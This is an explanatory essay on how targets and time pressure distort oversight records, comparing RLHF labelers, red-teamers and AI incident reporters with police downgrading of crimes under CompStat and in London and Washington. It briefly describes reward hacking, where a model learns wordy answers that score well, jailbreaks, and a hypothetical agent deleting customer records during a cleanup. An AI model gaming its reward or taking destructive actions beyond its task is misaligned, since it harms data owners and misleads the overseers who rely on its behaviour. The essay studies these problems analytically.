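# How performance pressure on human reporters distorts the data used to oversee AI

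## Who produces the data that AI oversight relies on, and what pressures do they work under?

AI oversight means checking how an AI system behaves and correcting it when it behaves badly. Much of it relies on records that people make. Paid workers rate a model's answers, testers try to make the model misbehave and write down what happened, and staff report things that went wrong once the system was in use. Developers use these records, called oversight data, to train, test or supervise an AI system. A reporter is anyone whose judgment turns an event into a record, including a police officer who writes up a burglary.

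Reporters may work against a timer or a quota, or for someone who wants the record to show a particular result. Police forces managed by crime statistics are a well-documented example of how such conditions distort records. Researchers have measured this much less in AI, so much of what follows about people who report on AI is inference.

### Labelers, red-teamers and incident reporters

A labeler is someone whom a company pays to rate, rank, correct or write model outputs. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this work for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The contractors ranked four to nine model answers to the same prompt, scored their quality from 1 to 7, and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts or harmful advice. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking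 of nine yields 36, so one careless ranking can put dozens of doubtful comparisons into the data.

Developers use the comparisons in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In an early version, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compared short stretches of an agent's behavior, and the agent learned to behave in the way the person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure for language models. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers that people wrote. Then they use the labelers' comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer. Last, they adjust the original model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

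The reward model usually rests on a formula from the 1950s, the Bradley–Terry model, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers:

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance. Training finds the scores that make the labelers' actual choices most likely. The standard formula treats all labelers alike. The data record which answer won, but not whether the labeler read both. Liu and colleagues also describe variants with a separate reliability setting for each labeler, though many of these assume that a person is equally reliable on every kind of question.

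Developers now train models with AI judges as well as human ratings, and for mathematics and code they also use programs that check whether an answer is right. But Liu and colleagues conclude that human feedback remains necessary where quality is subjective or depends on context, and they note that many systems with AI judges keep some human supervision as an anchor. Anthropic reports in its *Claude Opus 5 system card*, from July 2026, that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

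Red-teamers test AI models by trying to make them misbehave. A red-teamer might spend an afternoon trying to get a chatbot to give instructions it should refuse, by rewording the request or wrapping it in a story. When an attempt works, the red-teamer saves the exchange, names the kind of harm and rates how serious it is. Developers use these findings to repair the model, often by further training, and to judge whether it is ready for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes several such uses. OpenAI ran internal and external tests for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards, and fixed the problems they found. It compared Astra with its predecessor on difficult requests, some of them from human red-teamers. It also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which could include only those that someone had recorded.

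Anthropic likewise uses red-teaming by outside experts as part of the evidence for the risk assessments it publishes with each release. But for Opus 5, it skipped expert red-teaming on chemical and biological weapons and relied on automated tests, because the model was no more capable in that field than an earlier one.

Incident reporters record failures of AI systems in use. Suppose an engineer finds that an AI agent, told to tidy up a test database, has deleted customer records. The engineer can restore the backup and say nothing, or file a report. The company needs the report to find the fault and prevent a repeat. A regulator that receives reports from many companies can notice a pattern that no single company would see.

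### From event to count

Whatever the setting, a report passes through the same chain. Here it is for a burglary and for the deleted records:

| Step | Police | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| An event happens | Someone forces a back door and takes a laptop | An agent deletes customer records |
| Someone notices it | The householder comes home and calls the police | The engineer sees that records are missing |
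| The reporter decides whether to record it | The officer writes a crime report, or only gives advice | The engineer files a report, or only restores the backup |
| The reporter classifies it | Burglary, or theft and a damaged door | Harmful agent action, or ordinary software fault |
| A supervisor reviews it | A sergeant approves the report or sends it back | A team lead approves the report or asks for changes |
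| Someone counts it | The burglary enters the monthly figures | The incident enters the company's tally or goes to a regulator |

Under-recording means that a reporter makes no record of an event that the rules require them to record. Downgrading means that they record an event in a less serious category than the rules require. A supervisor can cause either by sending a report back with a hint. The final count reveals neither. For example, if an officer never writes up a burglary, the count is the same as if the burglary had not happened. To detect these failures, an auditor needs an upstream record, meaning one made before the reporter decided what to write, such as the householder's phone call or the agent's log of its own commands.

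The chain is shorter for a labeler. The software presents each event, a prompt with its answers, and the labeler rates nearly every item. OpenAI asked its InstructGPT labelers to skip only prompts whose task was very unclear. This leaves little room for under-recording, so labelers use their judgment almost entirely for classification. The original answers also stay on file, so a second person can rate them again.

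### Throughput pressure and outcome pressure

Throughput pressure is pressure to finish more items in less time, through timers, quotas or pay per item. Outcome pressure is pressure for the reports to show a particular result, such as less crime, no incidents or more successful attacks. The two pressures should produce different errors.

In a precinct with 100 burglaries and 100 thefts, officers hurried by throughput pressure might record ten burglaries as thefts and ten thefts as burglaries. Twenty records would be wrong, but the burglary total would still be 100. If the same officers had enough time but knew that burglary had to fall, they might record ten burglaries as thefts and make no other mistakes. Only ten records would be wrong, but the burglary total would be 10% too low. An auditor who looked only at the error rate would judge the second set of records to be better.

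In practice, the errors caused by haste are seldom so evenly balanced. A labeler short of time may fall back on a shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer, and this can bias the labels as consistently as an instruction from a manager. When such errors cancel and when they accumulate is a question for a formal model of misreporting. The example supports only the narrower claim that outcome pressure pushes errors in one direction from the start, while throughput pressure does so only if the shortcuts are biased.

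The sociologist Peter Blau described both pressures in government employment offices. When managers judged staff by the number of cases they handled, staff held quick interviews that did little for applicants. When managers counted job placements instead, staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. The work, and presumably the kind of people doing it, was the same under both measures.

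Labelers seem to face mostly throughput pressure. Red-teamers can face both throughput and outcome pressure, and the outcome pressure can go in either direction. A bounty rewards a successful attack, while a team close to its release date may hope for none. Incident reporters are more likely to feel pressure to stay silent than to report.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate government programs, described in the 1970s how relying on a number can corrupt it. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell thought of these as two laws, one about the number and one about the work it measures.

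Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had long had reasons to tamper with them, while until recently little had depended on the census. He also cited police departments that were judged by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case, and this was hard to check because there was no independent record of complaints.

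Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, coined it for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. As quoted in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999), the law is that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" in order to control something. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person account evidently by Goodhart himself, gives the background. In the early 1970s, central banks looked for the measure of the money supply that had most steadily tracked national income, and hence inflation, and made it their target. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart meant the line as a joke. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it the meaning most people now know, that a measure stops being reliable once people treat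 it as a target.

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law differ in their original wording in a way that matters here, though people often treat them as one. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the two closely related, add that Campbell's arguably came first, and suspect that writers have stretched Goodhart's until its meaning is unclear. Steele illustrates Goodhart's law with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June, so a government that wanted fewer births might restrict the sale of rings. Couples would marry without them. The count of rings sold would still be accurate, but it would no longer predict weddings. In Campbell's cases, somebody interferes with the count or with the work it is supposed to measure.

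Goodhart's law and Campbell's law can both apply to one AI system. Even if every labeler is careful and honest, the reward model will overrate some answers, and training will steer the language model toward them. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, and their example is wordy or repetitive answers that score well but that people dislike. This is an example of Goodhart's law that involves no misreporting. If the labelers rush, the comparisons are bad before training starts, which is the problem Campbell's law describes. More cautious training may help with reward hacking, but it does not show a developer which ratings a tired labeler rushed through.

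### Why policing, and where the comparison fails

Campbell's examples from other fields included a Soviet nail factory that could meet targets set by weight by making only its largest nails. The factory distorted its output, but its report of the tonnage may have been true. In policing, the reports themselves were distorted. Police commanders answered for figures that their own officers produced, most famously under CompStat, the New York Police Department's system of management by crime statistics. Policing is also a rare case in which outsiders later checked the records produced under such pressure, sometimes against upstream records such as emergency calls.

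Police evidence on outcome pressure applies less well to labelers than to red-teamers and incident reporters. A police commander looks better when recorded crime falls, but most labelers gain nothing when answer A beats answer B, because nobody judges them by what their ratings show. Companies may instead judge them by whether they agree with other people. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that OpenAI screened for labelers who agreed with one another. That could tempt a labeler to guess the majority view rather than to make the figures look good.

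The other limit of the police comparison is that a preference often has no single correct answer. Burglary has a legal definition, so an auditor who reads the call log and the officer's notes can usually tell whether the category was wrong, but nobody can do that for tone or creativity. The InstructGPT labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Lodoen and Orchard give 63% for labelers at Anthropic. Some of that disagreement is surely carelessness and some is honest difference of opinion, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much of each there is. Unclear or slanted instructions can also tilt ratings in one direction, even without time pressure. The comparison works best for ratings that depend on a fact, such as whether an answer invents a source, which a second reader with more time can check.

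## How did management targets change what police recorded?

The New York Police Department launched CompStat, short for "compare statistics", in 1994. *Expert Report of Eli B. Silverman & John A. Eterno* describes how it worked. Both men are academics who have studied CompStat for years, and Eterno is also a retired New York police captain. They wrote the report for Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer who was suing the city, so their conclusions serve one side of a lawsuit, but their account of CompStat's basic workings is less contentious.

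### From weekly figures to the podium

Before CompStat, crime figures reached headquarters three to six months late. Under CompStat, staff compiled a book of complaints and arrests, with each precinct's totals for the week, month and year to date. Senior officers met twice a week to review the figures and maps of recent crimes. A precinct commander whose burglaries had risen had to stand at a podium in front of superiors and fellow commanders and explain what had gone wrong and what would change. The department ranked commanders by their figures, their plans and how well they answered questions, and it often reassigned those who did badly.

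The meetings concentrated on index crimes, seven serious offenses that include robbery, burglary and grand larceny. A commander could lose a promotion over a run of burglaries, while a run of trespasses attracted little notice. Commanders also supervised the officers who wrote the crime reports and could send reports back, so the people judged on the crime figures had a good deal of control over them.

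The founders of CompStat wanted to give local commanders more authority and resources, and even harsh critics accepted that it had helped reduce serious crime. Other cities copied it. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) cites a 2011 survey in which 79% of the 166 police agencies that replied used CompStat.

### How a crime drops out of the count

In 2004 Robert Zink, then treasurer of the New York patrol officers' union, explained in the union's magazine how to fake a fall in crime. Officers could skip the report, record a felony as a misdemeanor, undervalue stolen property, count a series of crimes as one, or make reporting so hard that victims gave up. The union had its own objections to CompStat, and Zink's article was an accusation rather than an investigation. But retired officers later gave examples of several of these methods, and Schoolcraft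 recorded one of them on tape.

His recording concerns the simplest method, filing no report. At a roll call on October 12, 2009, a supervisor in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct mentioned that robberies had been "popping up". The supervisor told officers not to take a "61", the department's name for a complaint report, if a victim did not want to go back to the station to see the detectives. Department rules made no such exception. The robbery of someone who had to get to work, or who was afraid of being seen at a police station, would therefore be missing from the figures. This under-recording leaves no crime report for an auditor to review.

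Undervaluing stolen goods reduces recorded index crime because the law grades theft by value. In New York State, theft of goods worth more than $1,000 is generally grand larceny, a felony and an index crime, and theft of cheaper goods is usually a misdemeanor. An officer who writes down $900 for a $1,200 laptop removes one index crime from the count by falsifying only the value. A retired officer told Eterno and colleagues that values "were skewed so they didn't become grand larcenies", and that other thefts were recorded as lost property, which is not a crime.

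An officer can also report the facts accurately but classify them as a lesser offense. One retiree recalled that a commanding officer might "suggest" that a burglary was really a criminal trespass. Another described a clear robbery that was recorded as two misdemeanors, a larceny and an assault, on the grounds that the victim could not identify the robber, so the change made no difference. Splitting the robbery removes one index crime but adds a record to the total, so checking only whether officers filed fewer reports would not reveal the change.

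Merging does the opposite by combining several crimes into one report. Suppose a thief breaks into six cars on one street in a night and all six owners complain. If the precinct writes a single report, five crimes disappear from the count, although each owner has spoken to an officer and may believe that the police recorded the theft. Zink listed this method but cited no actual case, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the others.

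Finally, police can put pressure on the victim. In 2004 *Newsday* examined the 50th Precinct in the Bronx, where recorded crime had fallen 26% in three years and then rose 11% in the ten weeks after its commander left. Its reporters described officers who refused to take reports or kept questioning the people who complained. Subordinates said the commander had personally reviewed complaints two or three times to see whether a felony could be recorded as a lesser offense. Silverman and Eterno also heard supervisors on Schoolcraft's tapes haranguing officers about callbacks, in which a supervisor contacts the victim again after an officer has taken the report. A callback can correct a mistake, but it can also wear a victim down or turn up a doubt that justifies a less serious category.

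Some complaints were reclassified after the first report was on file. A retired member of a detective squad said that the squad received a copy of every complaint and could see when a follow-up form moved one into another category. The squad's copies were therefore a record of how complaints were classified before the change.

### What retired officers told the researchers

In their first survey, in 2008, Silverman and Eterno sent an anonymous questionnaire to the retired members of the association for captains and higher ranks, and 491 people completed it. Of these, 160 knew of changes to crime reports. Just over half of those 160 called the changes highly unethical, and another 24% called them moderately unethical. The rest apparently saw little wrong with them, which is plausible because a supervisor may change a report to correct an officer's mistake.

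The second survey, in 2012, covered all ranks. Eterno and colleagues emailed 4,069 people from the department's database of retirees willing to help in an emergency. After two reminders, they had 1,962 replies (48.2%). They dropped 45 people who had retired before 1981 and 147 who gave no usable retirement year, which left 1,770. They asked respondents whether they personally knew of reports that someone had changed to make the crime numbers look better. Respondents also rated several kinds of pressure from management from 1 (least) to 10 (most). Separate questions covered officers who failed to take reports and officers who reworded reports to downgrade the crime.

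| | Retired 1981–1993, before CompStat | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of reports changed to improve the figures | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Average pressure to reduce index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Average pressure to downgrade index crime | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Average pressure to report crime accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

Nearly a third of the officers who left before CompStat existed already knew of doctored reports, so the system did not create the practice. Little changed in its early years. The share of officers who knew of doctored reports rose only from 30.3% to 34.5%, the difference in pressure to downgrade crimes was not statistically significant, and pressure to report accurately increased. The large jump came among officers who retired in 2002 or later. Eterno and colleagues suggest that CompStat was productive at first but deteriorated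 as easy gains ran out. Recorded crime had fallen by more than 60% by 2001, but commanders still had to announce a further fall every year.

Each extra point of perceived pressure to downgrade crimes was associated with 36% higher odds that an officer knew about altered reports, after controlling for the other pressures, retirement year, rank, race, gender and education. The last four made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence that pressure caused the alterations than it may look, because asking officers how hard their managers pushed them to downgrade crimes is close to asking whether anyone downgraded crimes, and the same person answered both questions at one sitting.

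Critics can object that retired officers may be bitter or misremember, and that the survey collected impressions instead of examining crime reports. Eterno and colleagues reply that retirees can speak more freely than serving officers, and that people who volunteer to help their old department probably think well of it. To make recall easier, they asked only a few questions, and asked whether something had happened rather than exactly how often. They also think it very unlikely that many respondents were describing the same event, because the officers had worked in different decades and the department had 76 precincts. They concede that "personal knowledge" could include something a colleague had told the respondent.

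The questionnaire also makes the two later groups harder to compare. Its instructions limited everyone who retired in 1994 or later to experience since 1994. Someone who retired in 1996 had two years to report on and someone who retired in 2010 had sixteen, so the later retiree was more likely to have come across an altered report even if the practice had never changed. That could explain part of the jump after 2002. It poorly explains the gap between the last group and those who retired before CompStat, because the pre-CompStat retirees reported on their entire careers, although they had to think back more than 18 years.

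The researchers had not read the crime reports because the department would not let outsiders see them. In 2005 it refused even Mark Pomerantz, a former federal prosecutor who chaired the city's commission on police corruption. Pomerantz appealed to the mayor, lost, and resigned. In 2011 the police commissioner appointed three former prosecutors, but they reviewed the department's auditing system, not the complaints.

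Eterno and colleagues therefore looked for a record that the police did not control. City health figures show that emergency-room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline in assaults. Visits for assaults with firearms rose from 224 to 514, but 224 is oddly small for a city that had more than 600 murders in 1999. Hospitals may have been failing to code many of these injuries, in which case better coding would raise the count without any increase in violence.

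### Adrian Schoolcraft's recordings

Unlike survey answers, Schoolcraft's recordings preserved what supervisors said at the time. Silverman and Eterno, who reviewed the tapes for his lawsuit, describe supervisors telling officers not to take reports, doubting victims' stories and guessing how a prosecutor would handle a case. They interpreted this as pressure from CompStat passing from headquarters to the precinct and then to the patrol officer.

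On October 31, 2009, less than three weeks after the roll call about robberies, police officers and an ambulance crew entered Schoolcraft's apartment. A chief ordered the officers to take him into custody as an emotionally disturbed person, and he spent six days in a psychiatric hospital. The department's report attributed the decision partly to a fire department lieutenant, who judged Schoolcraft "potentially" disturbed and too irrational to refuse treatment. It also quoted the police department's own psychologist as saying that he was not a danger to himself or others. The report did not mention that officers had found a tape recorder on him. A second recorder in the apartment was still running, and Silverman and Eterno say that he sounds lucid on the recording.

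The department's quality assurance division had meanwhile investigated Schoolcraft's claims about crime reports. It finished in June 2010, but its findings became public only in 2012, when the journalist Graham Rayman obtained them. According to Silverman and Eterno, the division confirmed nearly everything he had alleged about downgrading in the precinct. The division was part of the police department and had no obvious reason to support an officer who had accused his own precinct. The city settled the lawsuit in 2015 for $600,000.

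Two other New York officers suffered after complaining about the figures. The department suspended Adyl Polanco and moved Robert Borrelli from a quiet precinct to the Bronx. Serving officers who saw this had good reason to keep quiet, so the surveys could have missed some of what they knew.

### James Patrick and the parliamentary inquiry

Police in England and Wales had worked under numerical targets for years, and some locally elected police commissioners kept setting them after the national government dropped its own. In November 2013, James Patrick, a constable who analyzed crime figures for London's Metropolitan Police, testified about the effects to Parliament's Public Administration Select Committee. He had run a report listing burglaries, then run it again after managers had reviewed the records. Burglaries on the first list were missing from the second because someone had moved them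 to other categories, such as criminal damage. He said robberies were likewise reclassified as thefts, and he estimated that the force was under-recording serious sexual offenses by 22 to 25%.

Patrick's method, comparing two versions of the same list, shows exactly which records changed. Somebody still has to read each of those records to learn whether the change was right, and a constable working largely alone could do that for only part of one force.

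*Caught Red-Handed*, the committee's April 2014 report, found strong evidence that forces under-recorded crime, particularly sexual offenses, and concluded that targets based on recorded crime gave officers an incentive to misrecord. The committee asked the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to tell police commissioners to stop setting such targets. It also criticized the ministry and the national statistics bodies as too passive. The members praised Patrick's courage in speaking out, and he resigned from the force that year. The committee had relied on witnesses and had not sampled crime records, which the police inspectorate did later in 2014.

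### The dispute in Washington, D.C.

In August 2025 President Donald Trump took temporary control of Washington's Metropolitan Police Department, saying that crime was out of control. The department's figures showed crime falling, and Trump alleged that officials had manipulated them. The department had already suspended a district commander, Michael Pulliam, over his crime statistics. The dispute gave Republicans in Congress a reason to find the figures false and Democrats a reason to find them sound.

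Republican staff interviewed eight district commanders, seven serving and one suspended, for the House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), which they released on December 14. The routine the commanders describe resembles CompStat, with more frequent meetings. They briefed the police chief, Pamela Smith, in person twice a week and by video three more times. One commander, whose district had about 13 robberies in a day, had to go first and explain how that could have happened. Several said the chief moved people out of their jobs after they brought bad news. Commander B (the staff withheld the names) recalled a bureau head who could not explain why the chief was only then hearing about a fight at a school. According to Commander B, she remarked that she would rather he made something up, and she transferred him the next day.

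The department publishes a daily crime report for residents and reporters that counts only nine kinds of felony. It includes assault with a dangerous weapon but not endangerment with a firearm, a newer offense for recklessly firing a gun without hitting anyone. Commander A described a shooting in which nobody was hit. The commander had reported it as assault with a dangerous weapon, but an assistant chief, after a call to a superior, directed that it be recorded as endangerment. Commander B described reports of a resident who came home to an open door and a missing television, which officers had classified as unlawful entry and theft. The daily report counts burglary but not unlawful entry.

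Five days later, Democratic staff of the House Oversight Committee responded with *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), which quotes the same eight commanders. Asked about pressure to move offenses into lesser categories, Commander D said, "I haven't experienced that." Commander F denied even indirect pressure to use the newer categories. Commander D also thought that most cases of firearm endangerment would previously have been recorded as unlawful discharge, a lesser crime, so the new category had made the record more serious. Commander B pointed out that a district that hid crimes would lose officers, because the chief sends people where the figures are high. All eight agreed that crime had fallen since 2023.

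Both reports make claims that go beyond their quoted evidence. The House Oversight Committee Democrats wrote that commanders "consistently" denied feeling pressure to downgrade, but Commander A had told interviewers that there was always pressure toward the unreported offenses. The committee's majority wrote that commanders were told many times to lower classifications, but its specific cases come from Commanders A and B. The Democrats complained that the majority had kept the full transcripts from the public, which left readers unable to check either side's selection of quotations. Commander B's two statements are compatible, because a commander can want accurate figures to get more officers and still fear a briefing at which those figures are high.

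A third inquiry, by the office of Jeanine Pirro, the federal prosecutor for the District, found that police had misclassified a significant number of reports in ways that made crime look lower, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Neither her office nor the committee found grounds for criminal charges. The Democrats cited a leaked draft from the same inquiry to argue that the problem was small. In the categories central to the majority's case, they pointed to ten aggravated assaults that should have been recorded as assaults with a dangerous weapon. They also pointed to six misclassified firearm endangerments, none of which should have been recorded as assault with a dangerous weapon.

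### What the internal investigation found

The police department's internal affairs bureau ran its own inquiry. By April 28, 2026, it had finished and upheld allegations against people in leadership positions, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026) to the interim police chief, Jeffery Carroll. The department did not publish the 554-page report, but journalists obtained it.

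The Washington Times (2026) reported that investigators linked 19 officers to misconduct over crime data and that 13 of them faced possible dismissal. In the largest single count, Captain George Donigian downgraded 360 theft reports to "taking property without right", an offense that the daily report leaves out. Donigian admitted labeling crimes wrongly and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff" at the briefings. Pulliam reclassified 157 offenses and said he did so to make them accurate. A lieutenant in the 7th District told investigators that everyone knew the district was "cooking the books".

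The dispute between the two congressional reports was mostly about assaults and guns, for which the prosecutor's draft gave small numbers. Donigian's thefts alone came to more than twenty times the 16 reports that the Democrats had quoted from the draft. Thefts are common and attract less attention than shootings, so theft counts are convenient to lower.

The investigators concluded that Chief Smith's treatment of subordinates had a "drastic and negative effect", but they did not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*. Smith, who resigned in December 2025, did not speak to them and has repeatedly denied manipulating the figures. If the investigators are right, the officers under her did not need an order to misclassify crimes, because they expected a humiliating briefing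 and knew which offenses the public would see.

The method was also in use before Smith became chief in 2023, so her briefings cannot have started it, though they may have encouraged it. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, quotes a sworn deposition in which an official said that in April 2018 he had asked a captain to solve "the theft problem", which was driving up the district's statistics. The captain's solution was to record thefts as taking property without right. According to court records, a lieutenant who helped devise it acknowledged that they used this offense because the department's crime report did not track it. In March 2019 another captain emailed officers asking them to reclassify minor thefts in the same way.

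The disciplinary cases were still unresolved in July 2026. Eleven of the 13 officers remained on leave and two had left the department, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Washington crime stats system experienced a systemic breakdown of internal controls* (2026). Carroll had earlier said that the accused could ask for a panel of senior officers to hear the evidence, Police1 reported. Some will probably argue that they were fixing errors, as a lawyer for one of the accused captains did in FOX 5 DC's *Several DC police leaders face termination amid crime data probe, Post reports*. She also said she believed other officials had altered figures to win promotion or stay in favor. Department policy forbids supervisors to change the classification in another officer's report, so even a captain who corrected a real mistake would have broken the rule.

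### From testimony to scale

The witnesses are convincing about motive and method. Retired officers in New York, a constable in London and captains in Washington give similar accounts of superiors who wanted lower crime figures and less serious categories that could lower them. Several had something to lose by talking. Schoolcraft's tapes and Donigian's admission do not depend on anyone's memory of what colleagues did.

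Testimony does not establish how much altered reports changed the crime rate, because it measures how many people knew of them rather than how many there were. The 55.5% of recent New York retirees who knew of altered reports could have been describing thousands of reports or a much smaller number that many colleagues had heard about. Donigian's 360 thefts are an actual count, but to judge their effect we would need to know how many thefts the district recorded over the same period and how many other officers had done the same without being caught.

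Downgrading, even when it is common, distorts the trend in recorded crime only if the share of crimes downgraded changes. If burglaries in a city really fall from 1,000 to 900 and officers downgrade 5% of them in both years, the records show 950 and then 855, still a 10% fall. If officers downgrade none in the first year and 5% in the second, the records show 1,000 and then 855, a fall of 14.5%. The New York surveys suggest that the share grew after 2002, but they do not establish the share before or after. In Washington, homicides, which are hard to hide, fell every year after 2023, and all eight commanders agreed that the improvement was real. To find out how much of a recorded fall came from downgrading, someone has to compare what victims first reported with what the police finally wrote down, for a sample of crimes from each year.

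## Which audits of police records found the distortion, and which missed it?

Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, compared what victims had first reported with what the police wrote down. It found that the 43 forces had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year (*Crime-recording*, 2014). Auditors in American cities mostly started from crime reports already on file, and some of them found error rates of only a few percent. Much of the difference comes from which records the auditors sampled.

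### Starting from the victim's call

Most people report a crime by telephone. The operator opens an incident log and gives it a code, such as "burglary". In many cases an officer then visits and decides whether to record a crime, and someone closes the log with a second code. The log stays on the system even if the officer records no crime, so HMIC sampled logs. It asked every force for all its logs from the 12 months to October 31, 2013. That period ended before HMIC announced the inspection, so no force could have improved its recording in anticipation.

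HMIC chose logs by their opening code, so its sample could include burglaries that officers had closed as something else. Suppose a caller describes a burglary in enough detail to require a crime record, but an officer closes the log as a "suspicious incident". A sample of logs closed as burglaries would leave it out. HMIC's method could miss a burglary that an operator first logged as a suspicious incident, but HMIC judged from experience that this was the smaller risk.

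Robbery and sexual offenses each make up only about 2% of recorded crime, so a simple random sample would have contained too few to measure. HMIC oversampled both and weighted the results to match the national mix of crimes. Auditors read the logs and listened to the calls, some of which lasted more than 45 minutes. They asked whether the caller had probably described a crime and whether there was any credible evidence to the contrary. The recording rules have used this test since 2002, and an officer's private doubts about the victim do not count as evidence. An expert from outside the team reviewed the results, and forces could dispute them.

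The auditors found 6,081 crimes in the incident logs, of which the police had recorded 4,922 (81%). In 24 forces, staff at a central office could also record some crimes directly, often while the victim was still on the phone. These forces had recorded 783 of the 799 crimes reported that way (98%), although most were minor cases that needed no urgent visit. After weighting, HMIC estimated that police nationally had recorded 81% of crimes across the two routes, plus or minus two percentage points.

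Forces had failed to record 33% of violent crimes and 26% of sexual offenses, compared with 14% of criminal damage and 11% of burglaries. A separate check of 316 rape reports found 37 with no crime record. Recording was worst on the separate computer systems that some specialist units used for cases such as child abuse, where the police had recorded only 500 of the 912 crimes HMIC found. The national estimate did not include these cases.

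Nearly all the errors were failures to record a crime. HMIC looked at almost 3,000 incidents in eight forces and found none in which police had recorded a crime they should have left out. Outcome pressure would produce this pattern, but so would reluctance to do paperwork.

Forces working under the same rules recorded very different shares of the crimes in their samples. Staffordshire had recorded 113 of the 117 crimes in its incident sample, and Hampshire 67 of 112. HMIC warned that these samples were too small to measure any one force precisely, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

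Sampling from logs still misses people who report a crime in person. One inspector was standing beside the clerk at a police station counter when a woman reported the theft of her handbag, her phone and £40. The clerk told her there would be no crime record unless she produced the phone's serial number, which the rules do not require. If the inspector had not been there, nobody could have discovered this later. HMIC calculated that 92% of recorded crime arrived by routes it could audit, but that figure leaves out everyone a clerk turned away. The true shortfall may therefore have been larger than 19%.

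### Why the recorded crimes looked accurate

Police can also cancel a crime after recording it, which British officers call "no-criming". This is proper when new, verifiable information shows that no crime took place, as when the owner of a "stolen" car remembers where it is parked. HMIC reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a rape, a robbery or a violent crime and judged 664 (20%) to be wrong. The wrong decisions included 220 of the 1,077 rape cancellations. In one case, a 13-year-old girl reported a rape by an 18-year-old. Officers investigated, found no witnesses or proof, and cancelled the record, apparently because they did not believe her. The rules did not allow them to cancel it for lack of proof. In more than 800 of the 3,246 cases, HMIC found no evidence that anyone had told the victim about the cancellation.

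HMIC also found that police had put 96% of the crimes they recorded in the right category. At the national rates, police record 810 of every 1,000 crimes that victims report to them and never record the other 190. They put about 32 of the 810 in the wrong category. They later cancel about 25, and if a fifth of those cancellations are mistakes, they wrongly remove about five crimes. An auditor who sampled only from the 810 would correctly conclude that police classify 96% of recorded crimes properly. A larger sample would make that figure more precise, but it would still contain none of the 190 unrecorded crimes.

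The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Crime Stats Audit* (2023) was of this narrower kind. Staff took a sample of assault-related reports and compared the officer's written account with the crime code. The two did not match in 3.1% of cases, close to the 4% that HMIC found among recorded crimes. The office did not try to verify the accounts, although it thought someone should. A report that undervalued a stolen laptop would pass this check, because its account and code would agree.

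Comparing officers' written accounts with the crime codes they assigned can uncover many misclassified crimes when officers change only the code. In 2014 the Los Angeles Times found that the city's police had recorded nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offenses in one year. The department's inspector general later found that police had been misclassifying serious assaults for years. A low error rate in this kind of audit can mean that officers are classifying crimes honestly, or that they are changing their accounts to fit the codes.

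### What the English audit left open about cause

HMIC analyzed the 1,159 crimes that the police had failed to record from incident logs. It mainly blamed inadequate supervision (about half of the cases) and staff who did not understand the rules (21%). In more than a quarter, the police or the victim had disengaged, for instance after a missed appointment, or the police had wrongly disbelieved the victim. In 19%, nobody had written down any reason. Ignorance of the rules is a believable explanation, since 34 of the 43 forces gave their frontline staff no basic training in recording crime.

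"Inadequate supervision" explains why nobody corrected an error, but not why an officer made it. The files can look the same whether a sergeant wanted fewer burglaries recorded or was too busy to read the log. An officer who left out a crime to meet a target is unlikely to have given that as the reason.

HMIC looked for direct evidence of pressure. It wrote to 20 people who had given evidence to the parliamentary inquiry and seemed to know of cases. One gave an interview and another sent a letter, but neither supplied anything that HMIC considered proof. Inspectors also interviewed a former Metropolitan Police officer who had made detailed allegations, with the same result.

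An online survey drew more than 17,000 responses from police officers and staff, over 8,600 of whom said they made decisions about recording crime. About a fifth reported pressure not to record a crime within the previous six months. They most often blamed their immediate supervisors or senior managers concerned with performance, and after that their workload. The survey does not establish that a fifth of all police were under such pressure, because respondents chose whether to answer and the response rate ranged from 0.3% of the workforce in one force to 36% in another.

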